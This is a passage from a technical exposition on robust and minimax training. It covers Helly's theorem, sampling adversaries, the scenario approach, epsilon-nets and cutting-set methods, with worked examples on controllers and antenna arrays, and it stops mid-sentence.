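Convexity in θ gives a bound that does not depend on d. The bound comes from Helly's theorem, by which a finite family of convex sets in n-dimensional space has a point common to all the sets if every n + 1 of them have a point in common.

Let F\* = min F, and suppose first that Φ is finite. For each adversary φ, let A_φ be the set of models whose loss against φ is below F\*. Each A_φ is convex because f is convex in θ. No model belongs to all of these sets, since its worst-case loss would then be below the minimum. By Helly's theorem, some n + 1 of the sets (or fewer) have no point in common. Every model therefore has a loss of at least F\* against one of the corresponding adversaries, so training on those adversaries alone gives the same optimal value, F\*. A limiting argument extends this to infinite Φ if Φ and Θ are compact and f is continuous.

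Shapiro proves the corresponding result for semi-infinite programs, with a bound of n constraints for n variables. Robust training has an extra variable t, which raises the bound to n + 1 but also guarantees the regularity condition his theorem requires. He traces this use of Helly's theorem to Levin's 1969 paper, *Application of E. Helly's theorem to convex programming, problems of best approximation*.

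For example, suppose a planner must place an ambulance station at a point θ in the plane, the adversary chooses the site of an accident in some region, and the loss is the distance from the station to the accident. The best location is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses the region. Since n = 2, at most three accident sites determine the circle's radius, however complicated the region is. Sometimes all three are necessary. If accidents can happen at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2, the optimal radius is about 1.155, but any two corners give a radius of 1.

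When the loss is differentiable in θ and the optimum θ\* is in the interior of Θ, the n + 1 adversaries have a simple interpretation. Each worst-case adversary at θ\* has a gradient that shows how moving θ would change its loss. At an optimum no direction reduces all these losses at once, so some weighted average of the gradients is zero. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 of the gradients are enough to form such an average. Let φᵢ be the corresponding adversaries and qᵢ their weights. Because f is convex in θ, every model satisfies

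Σ qᵢ f(θ, φᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ f(θ\*, φᵢ) = F\*.

No model can get its weighted average loss below F\*, so none can get its largest loss below F\* either.

Nobody can list these adversaries in advance, because the argument uses the worst adversaries at θ\*, and finding θ\* is the original problem. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) makes the same point about linear semi-infinite programs, where finding the few constraints that matter means solving a non-linear optimisation problem. Adaptive methods, such as the one in *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021), search for these constraints while solving the problem.

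### Drawing adversaries from an optimal mixture

The weights qᵢ form a mixture, a probability distribution from which the adversary could draw. More generally, if f is continuous and convex in θ, Θ and Φ are compact, and Θ is convex, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees an optimal mixture, a distribution q\* on Φ against which every model has an average loss of at least F\*. This distribution may be spread over infinitely many adversaries, but a modest random sample from it can replace it.

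Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and draw m adversaries independently from q\*. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average loss on the sample falls below F\* − ε/2 by e^(−mε²/2). To handle all models together, suppose that f has Lipschitz constant K in θ and that Θ is a ball of radius R. Cover Θ, instead of Φ, at radius ε/2K. By the volume bound this takes at most (1 + 4KR/ε)^n models. If

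m > 2n · ln(1 + 4KR/ε) / ε²,

the expected number of these models whose average falls below F\* − ε/2 is less than one, so some sample has no such model. Every other model is within ε/2K of one in the cover, which costs another ε/2. The average loss on the sample is therefore at least F\* − ε for every model. Since the maximum is at least the average, min F_S ≥ F\* − ε.

*Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, by Lipton and Young, proves the version for N models, where more than ln(N)/2ε² draws suffice. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently. *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), extends the technique to games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) combines sampling with a net over continuous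 parameters, as we do here, but for a game between two neural networks.

The bound does not depend on the dimension of Φ. With n = 10, KR = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 7,400 adversaries are enough. A robust learner needs only one damaging adversary on the list, and a second theorem by Lipton and Young uses this to shorten the list. The mean of 1 − f under q\* is at most 1 − F\*, so by Markov's inequality a single draw has a loss of at most F\* − ε(1 − F\*) with probability at most 1/(1 + ε). All m draws have losses this low with probability at most (1 + ε)^(−m). The length of the list then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and about 760 adversaries are enough in the example.

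Helly's theorem needs only 11 adversaries and introduces no error, so the sampling argument gives a worse count for a convex problem with n parameters. But the sampling argument also works without convexity, if the learner is allowed to randomise. Like Helly's theorem, it does not show how to find the list of adversaries, because drawing from q\* requires knowing the adversary's optimal mixture. Sampling uniformly from Φ instead does not carry the same guarantee.

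Lipton and colleagues show that if the table of losses has rank k, some mixture of at most k + 1 adversaries is exactly optimal. Rank k means that f(θ, φ) is a sum of k products aⱼ(θ)bⱼ(φ). A mixture then affects the average loss only through its averages of the k numbers bⱼ(φ), and by Carathéodory's theorem some mixture of at most k + 1 adversaries has the same averages.

### The right value can come with the wrong model

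Both Helly's theorem and the sampling argument give the optimal value, which is sense (b) of "suffices". Neither makes F_S accurate at every θ, and when F_S has several minimisers, training can still choose one that is not robust. *A numerical algorithm for attaining the Chebyshev bound in optimal learning* (2023) stresses that this can happen even when the original problem has a unique minimiser. For example, if θ ranges from 0 to 2, with f(θ, 1) = 1/2 and f(θ, 2) = 1/2 + (θ − 1)², the only robust optimum is θ = 1. But every θ minimises the loss on the list {1}, including θ = 0, whose worst-case loss is 1.5.

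That paper recovers a solution through regularisation. In robust training, adding a small penalty λ‖θ‖² to every loss ensures that any finite problem has only one minimiser. If the n + 1 adversaries give the same optimal value as all of Φ in the penalised problem, that minimiser is also optimal against all of Φ there. Its worst-case loss without the penalty is then at most F\* + λ‖θ\*‖². But the adversaries must be chosen after adding the penalty. With λ = 0.01 in the example, training on {1} gives θ = 0, which is no better than before, and a penalised value of 0.5, when the correct value is about 0.51. Training on {2} gives the correct value and θ ≈ 0.99, with a worst-case loss of about 0.5001.

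In the ambulance example, training on only two corners of the triangle puts the station halfway between them. The estimated radius is 1, about 13% too low, but the third corner is 1.73 away, 50% more than the optimal radius. The penalty also helps when the value is only approximate. If the list's penalised value is within ε of the true one, its minimiser is within √(ε/λ) of the penalised robust optimum, so halving this bound requires an error in the value four times smaller.

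For enclosing balls, researchers know exactly how the two guarantees differ. The lists are called core-sets, and their size depends on neither the number of points nor the dimension. *Approximate Cech Complexes in Low and High Dimensions* (2013) states that 1/ε points, rounded up, are enough to approximate the ball itself, and that some point sets need that many. *No dimension independent Core-Sets for Containment under Homothetics* (2010) proves that approximating only the radius takes about half as many, at most 1/(2ε + ε²), rounded up, plus one. For a tolerance of 10%, six points are enough for the radius, and ten if the centre must also work. The two points farthest apart in the set are enough to give the radius to within a factor of √2 in every dimension.

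### Neural networks and randomised learners

Neural networks are not convex in their weights. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the weights before and after the swap usually gives a worse function. The set of weights with a loss below some level is therefore not convex, and Helly's theorem does not apply. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) describes an extension of the theorem to some families of non-convex sets, with a different number h in place of n + 1. No small h is available for networks in general.

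The earlier example, in which adversary i harms only model i, can be recreated with a single parameter. Suppose the interval [0, 1] is divided into k pieces and every θ in piece i behaves like model i. If the list omits adversary i, the learner moves to piece i and the value drops from 1 to 0. So all k adversaries are needed just to get the value right, even though n = 1.

Now suppose the learner chooses a piece at random, and the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome. With equal probabilities, each adversary causes an average loss of 1/k. If the list omits one adversary, the learner can still reach a loss of 0, but the value is now off by 1/k instead of 1. Finding the exact value still requires all k adversaries. More generally, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that in some arbitrarily large games every exact equilibrium uses every option.

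Randomising helps because the average loss is linear in the learner's probabilities, whatever the shape of f. The minimax theorem therefore applies again, with the best randomised value in place of F\*, and the sampling argument based on averages still works. The shorter list from Markov's inequality is more limited, since its guarantee covers only single models. For a choice among a million models and ε = 0.1, 691 adversaries drawn from q\* are enough. Under the same assumptions as before, a network with a million weights needs about 740 million adversaries, which is impractical but still far fewer than the 2^784 in a net over pixel changes.

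In convex problems, randomising over models gains nothing, because the average of the models does at least as well against every adversary as the mixture does on average. Randomising can help against adversarial examples. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that its game has no equilibrium when the learner and the adversary are both deterministic, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that the order of play does not matter when both sides can randomise, although a best mixture of classifiers may not exist and the learner may only be able to approach the optimal value. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) derives a condition for the best mixture to beat the best single classifier when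 people alter their data in response to the classifier.

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) gives a method for finding a good mixture. It assumes an oracle that can train a model to have a low average loss under any given weighting of the adversaries. The method repeatedly shifts weight towards the adversaries against which recent models did badly, and the oracle trains a new model for each weighting. The result is a distribution over these models. If the oracle is within a factor α of optimal, the mixture is approximately within that factor too. Ordinary neural network training can serve as the oracle, but without a proven α.

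The mixture itself can be small, since the same sampling argument with the roles reversed shows that 691 models are enough against a million adversaries at ε = 0.1. However, storing 691 large networks takes a lot of space, and the guarantee covers only the average loss over the draw. It also fails if the attacker learns which model was drawn, because the attacker can then inflict F(θ) on each model, and the average of F(θ) is never below min F. If a developer draws one network and deploys it for a year, attackers have plenty of time to identify it, so the learner should draw again for each input. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) finds a related limit in problems with several objectives. A randomised solution is optimal for a single non-convex objective, but in general not for several, because the worst objective can depend on the model drawn.

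In classification, voting among models can sometimes avoid these problems. In the example with k pieces, if a loss of 1 means a wrong label, each adversary fools the models in only one piece, so a majority vote of models from three different pieces is always right. Lipton and Young use the same idea to build a single circuit from many. If a random model from the mixture has at least a 60% chance of being right on each of a million attacked inputs, some choice of 691 models gives a majority vote that is right on all of them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a similar result for robust classifiers, where the number of votes grows logarithmically with the number of adversaries. The resulting classifier need not belong to Θ.

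Voting does not always work. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies a learner that must do well on average under each of several data distributions. It proves that converting a randomised predictor into a deterministic one is computationally hard in general, even when fitting a model to data is easy. It also identifies a condition under which the conversion is efficient. Robot controllers pose a more basic problem because their outputs are usually continuous. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands steers the robot straight into it.

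## Randomly sampled adversaries

Drawing the list at random takes no design. Fix one model θ, and let ψ be its worst adversary. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, every adversary within ε/L of ψ causes a loss of at least F(θ) − ε, so the estimate F_S(θ) is accurate to within ε as soon as one draw lands in that ball. If each draw lands there with probability p, then m independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^m ≤ e^(−mp). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

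m ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

Here δ is the probability that no draw lands in the ball around ψ. In the mass-and-friction example, with L = 2, ε = 0.1 and uniform sampling, the ball is a square of side 0.1, so p = 0.01 and δ = 10^−6 requires 1,382 draws. If ψ is at a corner of Φ, three quarters of the square lies outside Φ, so p falls to 0.0025 and the number of draws rises to 5,527, compared with only 100 members in the fixed net.

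In d dimensions, p is (2ε/L)^d if the ball lies inside Φ and (ε/L)^d if ψ is at a corner. With ten parameters, p is 10^−10 in the first case, which requires 1.4 × 10^11 draws, and about 10^−13 in the second, which requires 1.4 × 10^14. The fixed net needs only 10^10 points.

Random draws have an advantage when only a few parameters matter and nobody knows which. If the loss depends on two of the ten, a draw is damaging enough whenever those two are close to their worst values. Then p is at least 0.0025, and 5,527 draws suffice. A developer can also change the distribution so that half of the draws are randomly chosen corners. If the worst case is at a corner, p is then at least 1/2,048 in ten dimensions, and about 28,300 draws suffice.

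Random sampling can work poorly in high dimension, even on very simple problems. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) studies the loss θ‖φ‖ − ‖φ‖², where θ is between 0 and 1, φ lies in the cube [−1, 1]^d, and ‖φ‖ is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The robust optimum is θ = 0, with a worst-case loss of 0 at the centre of the cube. In 20 dimensions, a million uniform draws gave an average error of about 0.25 in this loss. A draw comes within s of the centre with probability s^20, so the closest of a million draws is typically at a distance of about 0.5, where the loss is −0.25. An error of 0.01 would take about 10^20 draws. Training on the draws still finds the right model, θ = 0, but underestimates its worst-case loss.

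### All models at once

The calculation assumes a model chosen before the draws. Training chooses afterwards, and it favours models whose worst adversaries the sample happens to have missed. If Θ contains N models, the probability that the sample misleads about any of them is at most N times the probability for one, so

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / p

draws are enough, where p is now the smallest hitting probability of any model. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, use the same argument for finite families of controllers. With a million models and δ = 10^−6, the guarantee for all of them takes only twice as many draws as the guarantee for one.

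For continuous Θ, Assif P. K. and colleagues replace N by the number of functions in a cover of all the models' loss functions. For n parameters, ln N grows roughly in proportion to n. Their bound guarantees the optimal value, with p now the smallest probability, over all models, that a draw causes a loss above min F − ε/4. Extra models therefore require fairly few extra draws, and the number of draws grows exponentially in d because of p.

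If Θ is unbounded, p can be zero. In an example from the same paper, the adversary φ is a normally distributed number. The loss is 0 when φ ≤ θ and falls to −1 once φ is at least 1 above θ. Every model θ has a true worst-case loss of 0, because φ can be arbitrarily low. But for any finite list of adversaries, the learner can choose a θ more than 1 below all of them and reach a training loss of −1.

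A stronger requirement is that the sample form an r-cover, which makes F_S accurate at every θ whatever the number of parameters. For mass and friction with r = 0.05, divide the square into 400 cells of side 0.05. The sample is a cover if every cell contains a draw, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ after 400 · (ln 400 + ln(1/δ)) draws, or about 7,900 for δ = 10^−6. Most of these draws fall in cells that already have one. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, prove that the expected covering radius of m random points shrinks like (ln m / m)^(1/d). The best possible arrangement has a radius of order m^(−1/d), as *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) notes, so random sampling makes the radius larger by a logarithmic factor.

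### The scenario approach

Sampling becomes much more efficient if the learner may fail against a small fraction of adversaries. This is the idea of the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, applied to control problems. Train on m random adversaries, and let t = F_S(θ_S) be the training loss. The model fails against a new adversary φ if f(θ_S, φ) > t. The goal is for the probability of failure to be at most η. (The literature usually writes ε for this probability, but here ε is an error in the loss.)

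Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, state the main theorem. For a convex problem with k variables,

m ≥ (2/η) · (ln(1/δ) + k)

draws ensure that the failure probability is at most η, except with probability δ. With k = 10, η = 1% and δ = 10^−6, this gives 4,764 draws. In robust training the bound t is itself a variable, so k = n + 1, and a model with ten parameters needs 4,964. Alamo and colleagues lower this to 3,768 with a sharper estimate. High confidence costs little, since reducing δ to 10^−12 adds only about 2,760 draws to the original bound.

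The bound depends on neither the dimension of Φ nor a Lipschitz constant. The loss must be convex in θ but can be discontinuous in φ. To see why, suppose we draw m + 1 adversaries, train on the first m, and test on the last. If the model fails the test, adding the last adversary to the list would change the solution. In a convex problem with n parameters and a unique solution, any list contains at most n + 1 adversaries whose removal would change the solution, for the same reason that Helly's theorem lets n + 1 adversaries determine the optimal value. The draws are interchangeable, so the last one is among these with probability at most (n + 1)/(m + 1). With n = 10 and m = 4,964, the average failure probability is therefore at most 0.22%. The full theorem is harder to prove because it bounds the failure probability of almost every sample instead of the average.

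Campi and colleagues used the approach to tune a controller that cancels noise. The system's four coefficients depended on two uncertain numbers. They had to choose two parameters and the bound t. With η = 1% and δ = 10^−10, the theorem required 5,206 draws. The resulting controller keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 in at least 99% of the possible systems.

In high dimension, sampling can easily miss serious failures in the remaining 1%. Suppose a controller fails badly in a region of sup-norm radius 0.05 inside the ten-dimensional unit cube. The region has probability 10^−10, so 4,764 draws have less than one chance in two million of hitting it. The guarantee holds whether or not the region exists. In the 20-dimensional example above, the loss is linear in a single parameter, so a million draws also guarantee a failure probability of at most about 0.003% (with δ = 10^−6), yet the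 estimated worst-case loss is 0.25 too low.

### Hitting-set nets

Without convexity, training can memorise the sample. Suppose that for every finite set of environments, Θ contains a controller that works in those environments and fails in all others. Training on any number of draws then gives zero loss on those draws and a failure probability of 1. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) also shows by counterexample that the standard theorem cannot be applied directly, because the number of adversaries that determine the solution can be unbounded.

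A limit on the variety of failure regions prevents memorisation. For a fixed threshold t, the failure region of a model is the set of adversaries against which its loss exceeds t. A hitting-set net contains at least one adversary from every failure region whose probability is at least η, so any model that keeps its loss at or below t on the whole net has a failure probability below η. The guarantee covers every model in Θ, so training need not find a global optimum.

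The required length of the list depends on the VC dimension D of the failure regions, which is the size of the largest set of adversaries from which the regions can pick out every subset. In d dimensions, half-spaces and balls have D = d + 1, and axis-parallel boxes have D = 2d. Haussler and Welzl showed that a hitting-set net exists whose size depends only on η and D, even when Φ and the family of regions are infinite. *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (2017) gives a later form of the result, in which about (D/η) · log(1/η) points suffice and a random sample of that size is a net with constant probability. *Approximating a convex body by a polytope using the epsilon-net theorem* (2017) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with the theorem and Haussler and Welzl with bringing it into geometry.

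The proof uses a second, imaginary sample. Suppose m draws miss some region of probability at least η. If m is at least 8/η, another m draws will, with probability at least 1/2, hit that region at least ηm/2 times. Now pool all 2m draws and deal them at random into two batches. If a region contains at least ηm/2 of the pooled points, they all end up in the second batch with probability at most 2^(−ηm/2). There may be infinitely many regions, but they can pick out at most (2em/D)^D different subsets of 2m points. The original sample therefore misses a region with probability at most

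2 · (2em/D)^D · 2^(−ηm/2).

The last factor shrinks exponentially in m, while the one before it grows only as a power of m, so a large enough sample makes the bound as small as desired.

*Revisiting Random Points* (2022) gives a sample size equal to the larger of (4/η) · log(2/δ) and (8D/η) · log(8D/η), with logarithms to base 2. For half-space failure regions in ten dimensions, with η = 1% and δ = 10^−6, the formula gives about 115,000 draws. D may be far larger for a neural network. If it were a million, the formula would give about 24 billion draws with the same η and δ.

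Covers are a special case of hitting-set nets. If every ball of radius r centred in Φ has probability at least η, a hitting-set net for balls contains a point in each of them and is therefore an r-cover. But η must be as small as r^d, so the size of the net is again exponential in d. In classification, hitting-set nets are also useful within each image's set of perturbations.

### Guarantees for learned controllers

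Because these bounds become so large for neural networks, recent papers evaluate the trained model instead of all the models that training might have produced. The simplest method is to test it on fresh random draws. If it passes 1,375 such tests, then with δ = 10^−6 its failure probability is at most 1%, however many weights it has. If it fails, the developer can retrain it and test again, but must use new draws. Alamo and colleagues calculate how the number of tests should grow with each attempt so that the overall δ covers any number of attempts. The tenth attempt requires about 1,900 tests.

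Testing uses up data, which matters if the adversaries are recorded disturbances rather than simulator settings. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) derives a guarantee from the training data alone. After training, the user looks for a small subset of the sample that would have produced the same model. With 1,000 draws and δ = 10^−6, the failure probability is at most 5.4% if six adversaries suffice, and at most 7.7% if eleven do. The problem need not be convex, nor the solution optimal, but the solution must satisfy the requirement on every sampled adversary. The user can't know in advance how many draws will achieve a given η, and finding a small subset may mean retraining the model up to 1,000 times. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2025) extends an earlier theory, which also assesses the solution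 after training, to non-convex problems.

In some non-convex problems, the structure guarantees that a small subset of the sampled adversaries determines the solution. For example, if φ is a number added to the loss, the largest sampled φ is the worst for every model, so a single adversary determines the solution whatever the shape of the loss in θ. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) studies problems in which uncertainty enters additively.

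Pick-to-Learn, described in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025), builds the subset during training. It starts with an empty training set and an arbitrary initial controller. At each step it tests the current controller on all the unused data, moves the datum on which the controller fails worst into the training set, and retrains. It stops when the controller passes on all the remaining data. The fewer data end up in the training set, the smaller the bound on the failure probability. The training algorithm can be anything, including gradient descent on a neural network. Paccagnan and colleagues contrast this bound with those based on the VC dimension, which are often too loose to be informative for such controllers.

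Another way to apply the theory to neural networks is to make only part of the problem convex. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a network to certify that a controller will probably reach its goal without entering an unsafe region. The certificate must satisfy several inequalities at every state of the system, so the states act as adversaries. One method divides the state space into cells and bounds the network on each. It gives a full guarantee, but for a five-dimensional system it needed 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours.

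The alternative samples a million states. After ordinary training, it freezes all the layers except the last, which leaves a linear program that the scenario theorem covers. It took about 31 seconds in five dimensions and 94 seconds in ten. In ten dimensions, the inequalities hold except on a set of probability at most 0.013%, with δ = 10^−9. However, the certificate proves that the controller is safe only if they hold everywhere. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out a small set of violations, so their result is strong evidence of safety but not a proof.

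*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the convex theory to controllers that plan from recorded data.

### From failure probability to worst-case error

A small failure probability does limit the worst case if the loss changes gradually with the adversary, at a rate of at most L. Suppose the true worst-case loss F(θ_S) exceeds the training loss t by more than Lr. Then every adversary within r of the worst one also causes a loss above t, so the model fails on a whole ball of radius r. If every ball of radius r has probability greater than η, this contradicts a failure probability of at most η. F(θ_S) therefore exceeds t by at most Lr, and since t never exceeds min F, the trained model's worst-case loss is within Lr of the minimum.

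*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) proves a general version of this result. For uniform sampling in the unit cube with the sup norm, a ball of radius r centred at a corner has probability r^d, so a failure probability of η allows an error of up to L · η^(1/d). With L = 2 and η = 1%, this bound is 0.2 in two dimensions and about 1.26 in ten. The second bound is weak, because the loss can vary by at most 2 over the whole cube.

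Reducing the error to 0.1 in ten dimensions requires η to be about 10^−13. For a model with ten parameters, the scenario theorem then requires about 5 × 10^14 draws, roughly 50,000 times the size of the fixed net. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues observe that the number of draws grows like (1/ε)^d and that this growth seems inherent in using random samples to bound the optimal value. They also show that when the worst adversaries form a set of probability zero, as a single corner does under uniform sampling, the sampled solution almost surely violates some constraint of the full problem. In robust training, therefore, t is almost always below the true worst case, even if only slightly.

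The relevant d is the dimension of the set from which the adversaries are drawn. In one of their examples, a filter must detect a cyberattack on a power network despite unknown changes in load. Each disturbance is a function of time made up of 31 frequencies, but a single number between 0 and 1 determines all their amplitudes. A ball of radius r therefore has probability proportional to r, and the number of draws grows only like 1/ε. This approach would be hopeless if the amplitudes could vary independently.

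### Chance and attack

A small failure probability is a reasonable goal when the adversary is chosen at random. If a thousand robots go to independently chosen buildings and each has a 1% chance of failing, we expect ten failures, and the developer can decide whether that is tolerable. A harmful region of probability 10^−10 hardly matters for such a fleet. Where even rare failures are unacceptable, random testing requires many more samples. Showing that the failure probability is at most one in a billion takes about 14 billion successful tests at δ = 10^−6.

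The sampling probability also has to match how likely each situation is in use. Campi, Garatti and Prandini allow it to express either this likelihood or the importance the designer attaches to a situation, but only likelihood gives a rate of failure. Suppose a robot fails only when friction is in the lowest 1% of its range. Under uniform sampling its failure probability is 1%, but on an ice rink it may fail every time. If no set of environments is more than c times as likely in use as in training, the failure probability in use is at most cη. This probability doesn't measure severity, because a loss slightly above t counts the same as a disastrous one.

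η is a poor measure of safety against an attacker who searches for failures. Even an attacker who tries perturbations at random finds a failure of probability 1% after about 100 attempts on average, and one who knows the model can search far faster. For a linear predictor on 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, where each pixel can change by up to ρ, the signs of the weights immediately give the worst perturbation, which changes the output by 784ρ. A uniformly random perturbation typically changes the output by only about 16ρ, because most of the pixel changes cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random perturbation increases the output by even half the maximum with probability below 10^−42, so no feasible sample would contain such a perturbation.

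## Adding adversaries during training

Random draws ignore the model, which is why they can miss the few adversaries that break it. The exchange method searches for those adversaries directly and builds the list as training goes on:

1. Choose a tolerance ε and start with a list S of one adversary, such as the expected environment.
2. Train on the list to find a model θ_S that minimises F_S.
3. Search Φ for the adversary ψ that causes this model the greatest loss, so that f(θ_S, ψ) = F(θ_S).
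4. If F(θ_S) ≤ F_S(θ_S) + ε, stop. Otherwise add ψ to S and go back to step 2.

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, call this the cutting-set method because each new adversary cuts the current model out of the set of acceptable models. They present it as a simple version of older ideas, including Kelley's cutting-plane method.

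When the method stops, min F lies between F_S(θ_S) and F(θ_S), which differ by at most ε, so the model is within ε of the best possible. Unlike a fixed net, the method does not use the Lipschitz constant. If training ends δ above the minimum of F_S, the model is within ε + δ of the best possible.

For example, suppose a controller has one setting θ between 0 and 1. The ideal setting at friction φ is 4φ(1 − φ), which is 0 at both ends of the friction range and 1 in the middle, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the ideal. With ε = 0.1 and a first friction of 0.2, the method takes three rounds:

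| Round | Frictions on the list | θ_S | Loss on the list | Worst friction | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last round the two losses are equal, and θ = 0.5 is the exact optimum. Because L = 8 for this loss, a fixed net with the same tolerance would need 40 friction values.

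The loss on the list never falls from one round to the next, but the worst-case loss can rise, as it did here in the second round, so it makes sense to keep the best model found so far. After two rounds, we know that min F lies between 0.10 and 0.41.

### Why the method stops

Suppose a round adds ψ to the list. The method did not stop, so f(θ_S, ψ) > F_S(θ_S) + ε. Every adversary φᵢ already on the list satisfies f(θ_S, φᵢ) ≤ F_S(θ_S). The loss of this one model therefore differs by more than ε between ψ and φᵢ, and the Lipschitz condition gives

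L · dist(ψ, φᵢ) ≥ f(θ_S, ψ) − f(θ_S, φᵢ) > ε.

Each new adversary is more than ε/L from all the earlier ones, so the list is always an ε/L-packing and the method stops within M(ε/L) additions. The proof works without convexity and even if θ_S is a poor minimiser. L appears only in the bound on the number of rounds.

In the worst case, the list can be longer than a fixed net. For mass and friction with L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound M(0.05) is 400, while the fixed net has 100 members. With ten parameters, the bound is 20^10, or about 10^13, while the fixed net has 10^10 members.

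Some losses force the method to list every point of a packing. Take a largest ε/L-packing, and let s be the smallest distance between two of its points, so s > ε/L. Suppose there is one model for each point, whose loss is a tent of height Ls over that point and zero at all the others. The list starts with any point of the packing. As long as a point is missing from the list, training can choose that point's model, which has zero loss on the list, and the search then adds the point. The method stops only when the list contains all M(ε/L) points.

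Mutapcic and Boyd prove a different bound by counting models instead of adversaries. Suppose the developer wants a loss of at most a fixed target t, and that the loss changes by at most Gs when θ moves a distance s. In each round, training finds a model θ_k that meets the target on the list, and the search finds an adversary φ_k with f(θ_k, φ_k) > t + ε. Every later model θ_j must satisfy f(θ_j, φ_k) ≤ t, so θ_j is more than ε/G from θ_k. The models form a packing of Θ. If Θ lies in a ball of radius R, comparing volumes bounds the number of failed rounds by

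(1 + 2RG/ε)^n.

Mutapcic and Boyd omit the factor of 2 from the bound because their proof uses the diameter of each small ball as its radius. The bound doesn't depend on d, the number of adversary parameters. With two learner parameters and RG/ε = 10, it is 441. To minimise the worst-case loss instead of meeting a fixed target, one can treat t as another variable, which raises the exponent to n + 1.

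Both bounds are usually far too pessimistic. Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten rounds to reach a good solution. In one of their problems, 40 antennas together must receive a signal from one direction and reject signals from others. Each antenna may be slightly out of place in two coordinates, so d = 80. Even a grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2^80 points, about 10^24. The method reached a very good design in 10 rounds and met a strict tolerance in 20. With this design, the signal strength in the rejected directions was 0.205 when every antenna was in its planned place and 0.212 in the worst case. A design that assumed perfect placement achieved about 0.003, but small displacements ruined it.

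Retraining in each round can take little computation if it starts from the previous solution. In a test problem with 50 variables, this reduced the total number of optimisation steps over 20 rounds from 622 to 124. Mutapcic and Boyd also tried discarding adversaries that had become harmless, like friction 0.2 in the example above. This kept the list short but made progress slower and more erratic, though the method still converged.

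### The search in each round

The guarantee depends on step 3, which requires a global maximum over Φ. For a general Lipschitz loss, Nesterov's lower bound applies to each of these searches, so the exponential dependence on d remains. With ten parameters, a grid of 10^10 environments and a millisecond per evaluation, twenty rounds would take more than six years, or just over two days on a thousand processors. The advantage over a fixed net is that each training step uses only the short list, and the full grid is searched only once per round.

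Some problems have enough structure for a fast exact search. If the loss always rises or always falls with each parameter, the worst adversary is at a corner that one can identify directly. If the loss is linear in φ and Φ is an ellipsoid, a formula gives the maximum. In the antenna problem, fixing the phase of the combined signal lets one find each antenna's worst position separately. Trying 36 phases gives the worst case to within 0.76%.

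For a neural network or a simulator, the search is usually approximate and may stop at a local maximum. In the second round of the friction example, gradient ascent from a friction of 0.05 ends at 0, where the loss is 0.10, the same as the loss on the list. The method would then stop and return θ = 0.32, whose true worst-case loss is 0.46. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that approximate searches can make the method stop too early in this way, and they suggest searching with maximum effort before accepting a model.

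The packing argument still holds when the search is approximate. If the method only adds adversaries whose loss exceeds the list's maximum by more than ε, they are still more than ε/L apart, so the method still stops. The exact minimum of F_S is still a lower bound on min F. However, the upper bound on F(θ_S) no longer holds, so the final model is not guaranteed to be robust.

If each search is known to come within η of the true maximum, the final model is guaranteed to be within ε + η of the best. Alternatively, the search can produce a proven upper bound U on F(θ_S), for example by bounding the loss on each cell of a grid. Stopping only when U ≤ F_S(θ_S) + ε then guarantees a model within ε of the best, but the method may never meet this condition if the bounds are loose.

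### Multiplicative weights on a fixed list

When a list of k adversaries already exists, the learner can use the reweighting method from *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, which in each round t trains a new model θ_t on a weighted average of the losses. In that round, adversary φᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(η · (f(θ₁, φᵢ) + … + f(θ_{t−1}, φᵢ))),

where η now sets how quickly the weights change. After T rounds, the learner draws one of the T models at random.

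The proof compares two averages. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the weighted loss, averaged over the rounds, is at most √(2 ln k / T) below the average loss from the single most damaging adversary. But the weighted loss in any round is at most min F_S if training is exact, because the best robust model has a loss of at most min F_S against each adversary, and θ_t does at least as well on the weighted average. No adversary can therefore cause the random model an average loss above

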